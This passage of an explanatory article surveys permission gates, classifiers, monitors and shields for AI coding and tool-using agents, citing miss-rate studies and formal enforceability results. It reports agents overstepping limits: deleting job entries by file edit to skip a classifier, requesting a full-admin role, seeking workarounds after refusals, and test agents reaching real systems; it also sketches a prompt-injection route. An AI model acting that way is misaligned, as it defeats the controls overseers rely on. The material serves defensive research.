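### Why an independent test found 81% misses

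Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the classifier on deliberately ambiguous requests in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 prompts about four kinds of maintenance work: deleting old code branches, canceling jobs on a shared computer, restarting services and removing stored files. Some prompts named an exact target, and others were as vague as "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention". The test environment contained similar items the user had not authorized the agent to change, such as another person's job with almost the same name.

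Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 253 actions that would change something. Ji and colleagues classified each action as safe if it affected only authorized items and unsafe otherwise, then checked whether auto mode had allowed it.

| Actions | Unsafe actions allowed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| 160 that the classifier reviewed | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
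| 93 file edits that skipped the classifier | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 |

The file edits bypassed the review, although the agent wasn't trying to avoid it. When the usual command for canceling a job wasn't available, the agent sometimes deleted the job's entry from the file that listed the jobs. Claude Code treated this as ordinary editing within the project. The equivalent problem in a network is traffic that enters by a route the firewall doesn't cover.

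File edits explain only part of the difference from Anthropic's 17%, because the classifier still missed 70.3% of the unsafe actions it reviewed. The test cases matter more, since Ji and colleagues built their test around subtle mistakes. Anthropic's 52 actions came from real sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so they probably include few mistakes subtle enough to go unnoticed. In Ji and colleagues' test, the classifier often lacked the facts it needed because the agent had learned who owned each job from tool results, which the classifier doesn't see. The researchers say that the two rates aren't directly comparable and that theirs doesn't contradict Anthropic's.

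Both figures are also uncertain. The 17% miss rate represents about nine misses among 52 actions. If those actions were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Ji and colleagues estimate a range of 73.8% to 87.4% for their own rate. They used a single agent model and simulated commands. They also kept the records of jobs and stored files inside the project folder, so edits could skip the classifier more easily than in many real projects. Another model judged whether each action was safe, and a human reviewer agreed with it on 44 of 50 sampled actions.

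Auto mode made little difference overall. The agent completed 32.8% of these tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% with no permission checks. The classifier prevented some harmful actions but also stopped some legitimate ones.

Nobody has published a repeat of the test on the current classifier. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) reports that file operations inside the working directory still skipped the classifier in version 2.1.288. But the classifier's own errors may have changed, because models differ greatly at this kind of judgment. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tested whether models could distinguish authorized from unauthorized uses of the same operation. In one set of 24 pairs, Qwen3.5-9B judged both cases correctly in four pairs, while the larger Qwen3.5-27B did so in 23.

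### The case for a classifier and the case for fixed rules

Anthropic argues that auto mode should be compared with what people actually do, which is to approve nearly everything or turn the prompts off. Its customer Gusto, a payroll company, adopted auto mode because engineers were so tired of prompts that they had begun to bypass the checks. Another customer, Garner Health, no longer depends on command allow-lists that staff maintain by hand.

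A classifier can also enforce limits that a pattern can't express. In one incident at Anthropic, an employee asked Claude for read-only access to billing information, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. A rule that permits the agent to assign roles would have allowed this, but the classifier detected that the role didn't match the request.

Permission lists can't enforce many of the limits that developers want. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined security rules that developers had written for Claude Code in ordinary language, such as "never commit secrets". It estimated that the tool's built-in controls could enforce 16.6% of them, and a check by human reviewers showed that this estimate was too high. A permission pattern can block a command or a file path, but it can't detect whether a file contains a secret.

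Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, accepts that constant prompts don't keep people safe and that auto mode is an improvement. But the classifier let through 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study. Willison worries more about attackers than accidents, and gives the example of a project whose instructions tell the agent to use a program to download files before running the tests. Even if the program were malicious, the command would look like routine preparation, and Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could catch it. Willison would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

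Anthropic has evidence that such attacks rarely work. Another company, Trajectory Labs, tried 72 injected instructions ten times each, and none succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks turned off, so the test shows little about how much the classifier added. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is a more useful comparison. Attacks on it succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Codex's automatic reviewer.

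People who prefer fixed rules also object that none of the classifier's miss rates is an upper limit. The rates of 7%, 11%, 17% and 81% are averages over particular sets of actions, and a new kind of task could produce a different one. An attacker can also search for actions the classifier tends to miss. Fixed rules can be wrong too, as Wool's firewalls show, but an administrator can read them and work out in advance which calls they will refuse.

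However, fixed rules take more work to maintain. Anthropic describes its sandbox as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure it for each new capability. Sandboxing can also save work, because a person doesn't need to approve a command that can't reach anything important. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84%.

Users can combine these methods. In auto mode, Claude Code still applies deny rules before the classifier, so an organization can write fixed rules for the few actions it never wants and leave the rest to the classifier. Anthropic says auto mode doesn't replace careful human review of changes to critical systems. Reviewers are more likely to be careful if they aren't also approving fifty routine commands.

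## What can a list guarantee when its limits must not be exceeded?

An average error rate may be acceptable for a coding agent on a hobby project, but a bank may need to know that its payment agent will never send more than a set amount. An exclusive allow-list can provide that kind of certainty, but only about which actions take place and only under certain conditions.

### Four conditions for a guarantee

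Let L be the list of permitted actions. The guarantee is that every action that takes effect belongs to L. It depends on four conditions:

1. Every action passes through the check before it takes effect.
2. The checker reads each action the same way as the program that carries it out.
3. The list and the boundary are configured as the administrator believes.
4. The restricted party can't change the list, the checker or the boundary.

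Under the first condition, any action that took effect must have passed the check, so what the checker read was on the list in force. Under the third and fourth conditions, that list is L. Under the second condition, the program did what the checker read, so the action belongs to L. This argument does not depend on what the agent wants or how capable it is, so the guarantee covers new attacks as well as honest mistakes.

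The first condition is complete mediation, and parsing gaps break the second. The third is easy to overlook because a faulty boundary may look like a working one until something crosses it. In four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026, test agents reached real outside systems because a misconfiguration had left their supposedly isolated environment connected to the internet. Anthropic judged the agents' conduct reckless but believes the incidents would not have happened if the isolation had been in place. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that it had relied largely on this one layer of defense and recommended verifying the configuration before every evaluation.

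The fourth condition fails if, for example, an agent may edit any file in a project, including the one that contains its permission rules. The agent can then grant itself any other permission by editing that file.

Millstone and colleagues state similar conditions for their boundary and add some that matter when different agents have different policies. The platform must attach the agent's identity to each call, because an agent that could choose its own identity could choose one with a looser policy. If a call waits for human approval, the approval must apply only to the exact call the person reviewed. They prove that the data owner's limit holds under these conditions, then test separately whether their code behaves like the model in the proof.

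Even when all four conditions hold, the list guarantees only that no unlisted action occurs. It can guarantee that no harm occurs only if nothing on the list can do harm, alone or in combination, and few useful tools meet that requirement. In one of Millstone and colleagues' trials, an agent used the number of rows in a filtered result to learn about data it wasn't allowed to see. Similarly, someone who can't read a salary but can count the employees who earn more than a given amount can work out the salary by changing the amount. Every query is permitted, and the hidden field never appears in a response.

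### Schneider's limit on monitors

A monitor can remember what has already happened, so it can do more than compare single actions with a list. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if it can only watch a program's steps and halt the program before a step that would break a rule. Schneider counts firewalls among these monitors.

Such a monitor doesn't know what the program will do next or what it would have done in other circumstances. A rule that it can enforce must therefore meet three requirements:

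- Each run of the program either obeys the rule or breaks it, regardless of any other run.
- If a run has broken the rule so far, no later step can put it right. The program might stop before taking that step.
- Every run that breaks the rule does so after a finite number of steps.

Rules that meet all three are called safety properties. Let P be the set of acceptable runs. P is a safety property if, for every run s outside P, there is some step i such that no continuation of the first i steps of s is in P. "Safety" in this technical sense doesn't mean that an acceptable run is harmless.

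Schneider's example of an enforceable rule is that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor only has to record whether a read has happened. It permits everything before the read and everything except sending afterward, so in effect it has two lists and a rule for switching between them. An ordinary allow-list or deny-list is a simpler case with only one list. Schneider's result therefore gives no reason to prefer one kind over the other.

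No such monitor can enforce, for example, the rule that every customer who pays will eventually receive the service. However long the customer has waited, the seller might still deliver, so no finite run proves a violation. The monitor can enforce a weaker rule, that a seller who has taken a payment may do nothing except deliver, but a seller who does nothing at all also obeys it. For the same reason, a list can stop an agent from deleting a backup but can't make it create one.

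Adding a deadline turns the promise into a safety property, because a missed deadline is visible in a finite run. The monitor can enforce a deadline counted in the program's own steps, but not one measured in seconds, because halting the program doesn't stop the clock. So a property must be a safety property for the monitor to enforce it, but that isn't always enough.

A monitor can also prevent violations of an unenforceable rule by enforcing a stricter one. The strictest such rule permits no runs, so it prevents every violation but also blocks all useful work.

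Schneider's result assumes that the monitor sees every relevant step and that the program can't alter the monitor. Someone also has to define those steps correctly. The rule about sending after reading works only if "send" covers every way of sending, and Schneider warns that some may be "buried deep within the bowels of the target". For example, a coding agent can send data by running a Python script that opens a network connection, and a rule that mentions only the email tool would miss this.

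### Which limits a gate can enforce on tool calls

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, extends Schneider's analysis to agents whose tool calls can't be undone. Ray considers a gate that decides on each call before it runs. The gate must never let a violation through, and it must never block or alter a run that obeys the policy. Ray proves that a gate can meet both requirements only for safety properties, and only if it can track the information the policy depends on.

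Ray's examples concern an assistant that handles email and payments:

| Policy | Can the gate enforce it? |
|---|---|
| Send nothing after the user revokes access | Yes, by remembering the revocation |
| Keep each recipient's total payments for a day under a cap | Yes, by keeping a running total |
| Never email personal information to an unapproved recipient | Only as well as it can recognize personal information |
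| Follow every payment with a confirmation eventually | No |

Suppose the daily cap is $100 and the agent tries to pay one recipient $60, $30 and then $20. The gate permits the first two payments and refuses the third, which would bring the total to $110. A list that only limits each payment to $100 would permit all three.

The last policy fails because the gate has to decide about the payment before anyone knows whether a confirmation will follow. It can't take the money back if it permits the payment, and it may block a run in which the confirmation would have come if it refuses. A monitor that can hold the payment until the confirmation arrives could enforce the policy, but that changes the order of events, which isn't always possible.

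The policy on personal information is a safety property, but no simple test identifies personal information in free text. If a classifier makes that decision, the policy is no longer guaranteed, only enforced with some error rate. Ray shows that any given information about a call allows a best possible trade-off between missed violations and mistaken blocks, which no combination of rules using the same information can improve on. Calibrating the classifier on examples can provide a statistical limit on misses, but meeting a strict limit may require blocking everything. The limit also assumes that future violations resemble the examples, and an attacker can deliberately make them different.

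### Violations that no single run reveals

Some rules fail Schneider's first requirement because a violation can be seen only by comparing different runs. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain et al., 2026) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that may tell others when its user is free but may not reveal why they are busy.

Suppose the user has an appointment at noon on Tuesday and is free at 10 a.m. and 2 p.m. The assistant offers 10 a.m. if the appointment is an ordinary meeting and 2 p.m. if it is a confidential interview. Both offers are true and contain only permitted information, but somebody who knows this pattern can tell from an offer of 2 p.m. that the user has a confidential interview.

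Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm can't detect any violation of this kind. Each run obeys the rule on its own, so flagging any of them would be a false alarm. A better model or a more detailed list doesn't change this.

The study also tested nine language models as judges. The models approved nearly every individual action, but identified the problem when given both runs together. None of the six existing guardrails it surveyed compares runs. If an agent's choices are partly random, even comparing runs provides only statistical evidence, because two offers might differ by chance.

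A monitor can still prevent the leak if its operators accept false alarms. It could block every message to outsiders once the assistant has read the reason for an appointment, much as a strict information-flow policy blocks consequential actions after untrusted input. Giving the assistant a calendar that shows only free and busy times is often less disruptive. Its offers then can't depend on the reasons, because it never receives them. This works for scheduling but not for tasks in which the agent needs the confidential information.

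Other harmful combinations appear within one run, and a monitor with enough memory can catch them. In another of Pandey and colleagues' tests, an agent took actions that were each permitted but together exceeded the user's consent in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that checked only whether each action fitted the user's intent made no measurable difference, but one that tracked the combination eliminated the problem.

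### Computing the safe actions for each state

Halting a program prevents harm only if stopping at that point is harmless. A car speeding toward a cliff has to brake long before the edge, so a monitor that intervenes only when the next step would take the car over acts too late.

Shielding addresses this by planning ahead. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues developed it for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward (*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, 2017). At each step, a shield either gives the learner a list of safe actions, which changes with the state of the environment, or replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one.

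Computing the list requires a specification, which defines what must never happen, and a simplified model of how the environment can behave. The method treats the problem as a game in which the environment may do anything that the model allows. It starts with every state that doesn't already violate the specification. It then repeatedly removes any state in which the environment has a move that leaves the agent with no action leading to one of the remaining states. When there is nothing left to remove, the remaining set W contains the states from which the agent can always avoid a violation. If δ(g, l, a) is the state that follows when the agent takes action a in state g after observing l, the list of safe actions is:

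{a : δ(g, l, a) is in W}

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a water tank that holds 100 liters and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve adds 1 to 2 liters a second, while 0 to 1 liter a second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds, so in the worst case opening it adds 3 × 2 = 6 liters before it can close again. A tank at 93 liters can then reach 99, but one at 94 can reach 100, which the specification forbids. The shield therefore does not let the valve open when the level is above 93, and it opens the valve early enough to keep the tank from running dry.

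A fixed list that includes "open the valve" would permit that action at 98 liters. Moments later, the agent might have to choose between allowing an overflow and closing the valve too soon, either of which would violate the specification.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield prevents every violation and forbids an action only when the modeled environment could then force a violation. Both results apply only to environments that behave as the model allows. For example, they don't cover a pipe that could actually deliver 3 liters a second, in which case opening the valve at 93 liters might raise the level to 102.

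The shield also has to stay on after training. If it silently replaces unsafe choices with safe ones and the learner receives the resulting reward, training doesn't teach the learner to avoid unsafe choices.

### Shields for language-model agents

Several recent systems apply these methods to agents that use tools. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, which checks each proposed call against earlier calls. For example, a shop's customer-service agent must identify the customer before it looks up an order. The order must also belong to that customer, so identifying one person doesn't give access to another's purchases. If a proposed call breaks a rule, Agent-C has the model generate another, up to a retry limit.

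On retail and airline tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the rules 77.4% of the time without Agent-C, and GPT-5 83.7%. With Agent-C, both reached 100%. As with Uppala's proxy, the perfect scores follow from the design. The increase in useful work is more informative. The share of tasks completed while following the rules rose from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5.

Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, adapt shielding more directly. Their system converts a written manual into temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events, and then solves a game in which the environment chooses the result of each tool call. In their example, a company's travel manual has three rules:

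- Check the distance before any booking.
- Don't book a flight for a trip of less than 500 km.
- Book business class only if the trip is urgent and no economy seat is available.

An employee asks for a business-class trip from Toronto to Chicago and gives no urgent reason. At first, the shield blocks every booking and tells the agent to check the distance. The distance is 700 km, so the shield then allows flights, but it still blocks business class and suggests economy. It tracks each route separately, so checking the distance to Chicago doesn't permit a booking to Montreal.

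Until the agent reaches a limit on the number of calls, the shield also blocks it from declaring the task finished before it has made a booking. This resembles Schneider's weaker rule for the seller. The shield can keep suggesting the next step, but it can't guarantee that the booking will ever succeed.

Anand and colleagues measured the share of tasks that an agent completed correctly in all five of its attempts. The shield raised this share for both GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 in each of four sets of tasks. The smallest improvement was from 23% to 26% and the largest from 34% to 61%. Even with the shield, both models failed at least one of the five attempts on at least a fifth of the tasks in every set, so enforcing rules on an agent's calls doesn't by itself make the agent reliable.

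The guarantee also covers only the system's translation of the rules. One language model translates the manual, another writes test cases from it, and ordinary software checks the translation against the tests. Anand and colleagues say that agreement is evidence of a good translation but doesn't prove that it captures every requirement. Another model reads tool results written in ordinary language. If it misread 300 km as 700 km, the shield would permit a flight that the manual forbids.

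Other systems are meant to make such mistakes easier to find. *Tether* (2026) describes a method in which a language model tries to prove that a policy can never lead to a stated bad outcome, or to find a sequence of actions that does. The proof-checking language Lean verifies the proof, so a false proof won't be accepted if the model makes a mistake. People still have to describe the bad outcome correctly and make sure the harness applies the policy. The policy in the experiments had 24 rules, plus many allow-lists and exemptions for file paths, and *Tether* calls writing such policies "tedious and error-prone".

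*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) separates each rule into assumptions about the environment and requirements for the agent. For the water tank, the maximum inflow would be an assumption and the valve limit a requirement. An engineer could then test the inflow assumption instead of discovering it after an overflow.

### When the restricted party can plan

An agent can react to being blocked, unlike a packet dropped by a firewall, although the packet's sender may try again. The agent receives the refusal as part of its next input and can immediately look for another way to reach the same goal, even if it isn't malicious. Anthropic has observed that agents often look for other ways to finish a task when the intended one isn't possible, which makes them more likely to go outside the task's scope.

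Repeated attempts make a small error rate more serious. If a checker misses each forbidden attempt with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a miss rate of 1% and 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is about 63%. Real attempts aren't independent. An agent that repeats the same blocked call may never get through, while one that learns from each refusal may succeed sooner. If the four conditions hold, no unlisted action gets through, no matter how many times the agent tries. This is the main advantage of a guarantee over a low error rate when the restricted party can plan.

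A capable planner is also more likely to discover any case where the conditions fail. It may find an unchecked route or a form of a command that the checker misreads, or it may combine permitted actions to get the same result as a forbidden one.

Blocking an action can change what an agent proposes next. Ray shows that when this happens, records of unrestricted runs are generally not enough to predict how well the restricted system will work. Developers therefore need to test the agent with the restriction in place and let it continue after refusals.

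They can also give the agent less reason to look for a way around the limits. In Anand and colleagues' experiments, agents that were blocked without guidance often repeated the same call, whereas MENTOR suggests a permitted next step. Anthropic advises evaluators to confirm that a task is solvable before they run it, and to state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as facts about the environment that may be false.

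A second boundary helps if the first one fails. Schneider notes that when monitors run in series, an action has to satisfy the rules of all of them. The benefit is smaller if both boundaries depend on the same configuration file, because one mistake can disable both.

### Listing permitted effects instead of actions

All of these methods restrict an agent's actions, but a planner may be able to cause the same harm through different actions. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner proposed listing the permitted effects instead. A robot that moves a box across a room might knock over a vase, and its designer can't list every such accident in advance. Under Turner's proposal, the designer lists a few acceptable changes to objects, and the agent loses reward for causing any other change.

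The agent keeps probabilities for what each object is. Suppose it is 90% sure that a vase is intact and 10% sure that it is broken, and after the agent moves, it is 10% sure that the vase is intact and 90% sure that it is broken. A probability of 0.8 has shifted from "intact" to "broken". If that change isn't on the list, the agent receives a penalty proportional to the shift. Each change on the list has a direction, so the list can permit repairing a vase without permitting breaking one. The list can also be learned from examples of acceptable changes.

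Turner tested the idea in 100 randomly generated grid worlds, none larger than five squares by five. An ordinary learning agent, rewarded for reaching a goal quickly and not penalized for breaking things, broke more than 80 objects. With moderate noise in the agents' perception, the restricted agent completed every world without breaking anything. With more noise, it failed to reach the goal in up to 10 of the 100 worlds.

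The proposal resembles default-deny because an effect that nobody considered counts as unacceptable. But it penalizes unacceptable effects and doesn't prevent them. If the reward for reaching the goal is large enough, the agent can do better by breaking the vase and accepting the penalty. The results come from small, simple worlds and don't provide the kind of guarantee that a shield offers.

Turner acknowledged several other problems. The most serious was that the agent might interfere with people, because the penalty applied to unlisted changes no matter who caused them. An agent could avoid penalties by stopping people from changing things or by locking objects away.

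The method also depends on how the agent classifies objects. If the agent comes to classify a floor as a collection of separate tiles, it may no longer count removing a tile as damage to the floor. Some harm doesn't change an object's class. A hard drive erased by a magnet, for instance, is still a hard drive. This is a version of the mismatch between checker and executor, because the list is written in the agent's categories, which can miss harm to the actual objects.

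Critics focused on the interference. One argued that a safeguard should at least not make a well-behaved agent worse, but that this one would, by giving the agent a reason to reduce everyone's impact on the world. Another suggested penalizing only changes that would not have happened if the agent had done nothing. Turner replied that people react to what an agent does, so the agent would still have a reason to control their reactions.

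Another objection was that some tasks, such as making money, unavoidably have many side effects. An agent would need to understand its user's values in detail to tell the good effects from the bad, and an agent that understood them that well might not need the list. Turner answered that developers may not know whether an agent has understood those values correctly, so a separate limit is still useful as a backup.

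Turner now considers it a misconception to treat a reward as a statement of the agent's goal, as the proposal does. Rewards adjust a system's behavior during training, but the trained system doesn't necessarily aim to obtain them. An agent that lost reward for breaking vases in training may therefore not have learned to protect vases, and could behave differently in a new setting. A harness or a shield doesn't depend on the goals the agent has learned, because it checks each action when the agent attempts it. It does need a rule or a model that connects the action to the harm, and Turner's list of effects was meant to avoid that need.
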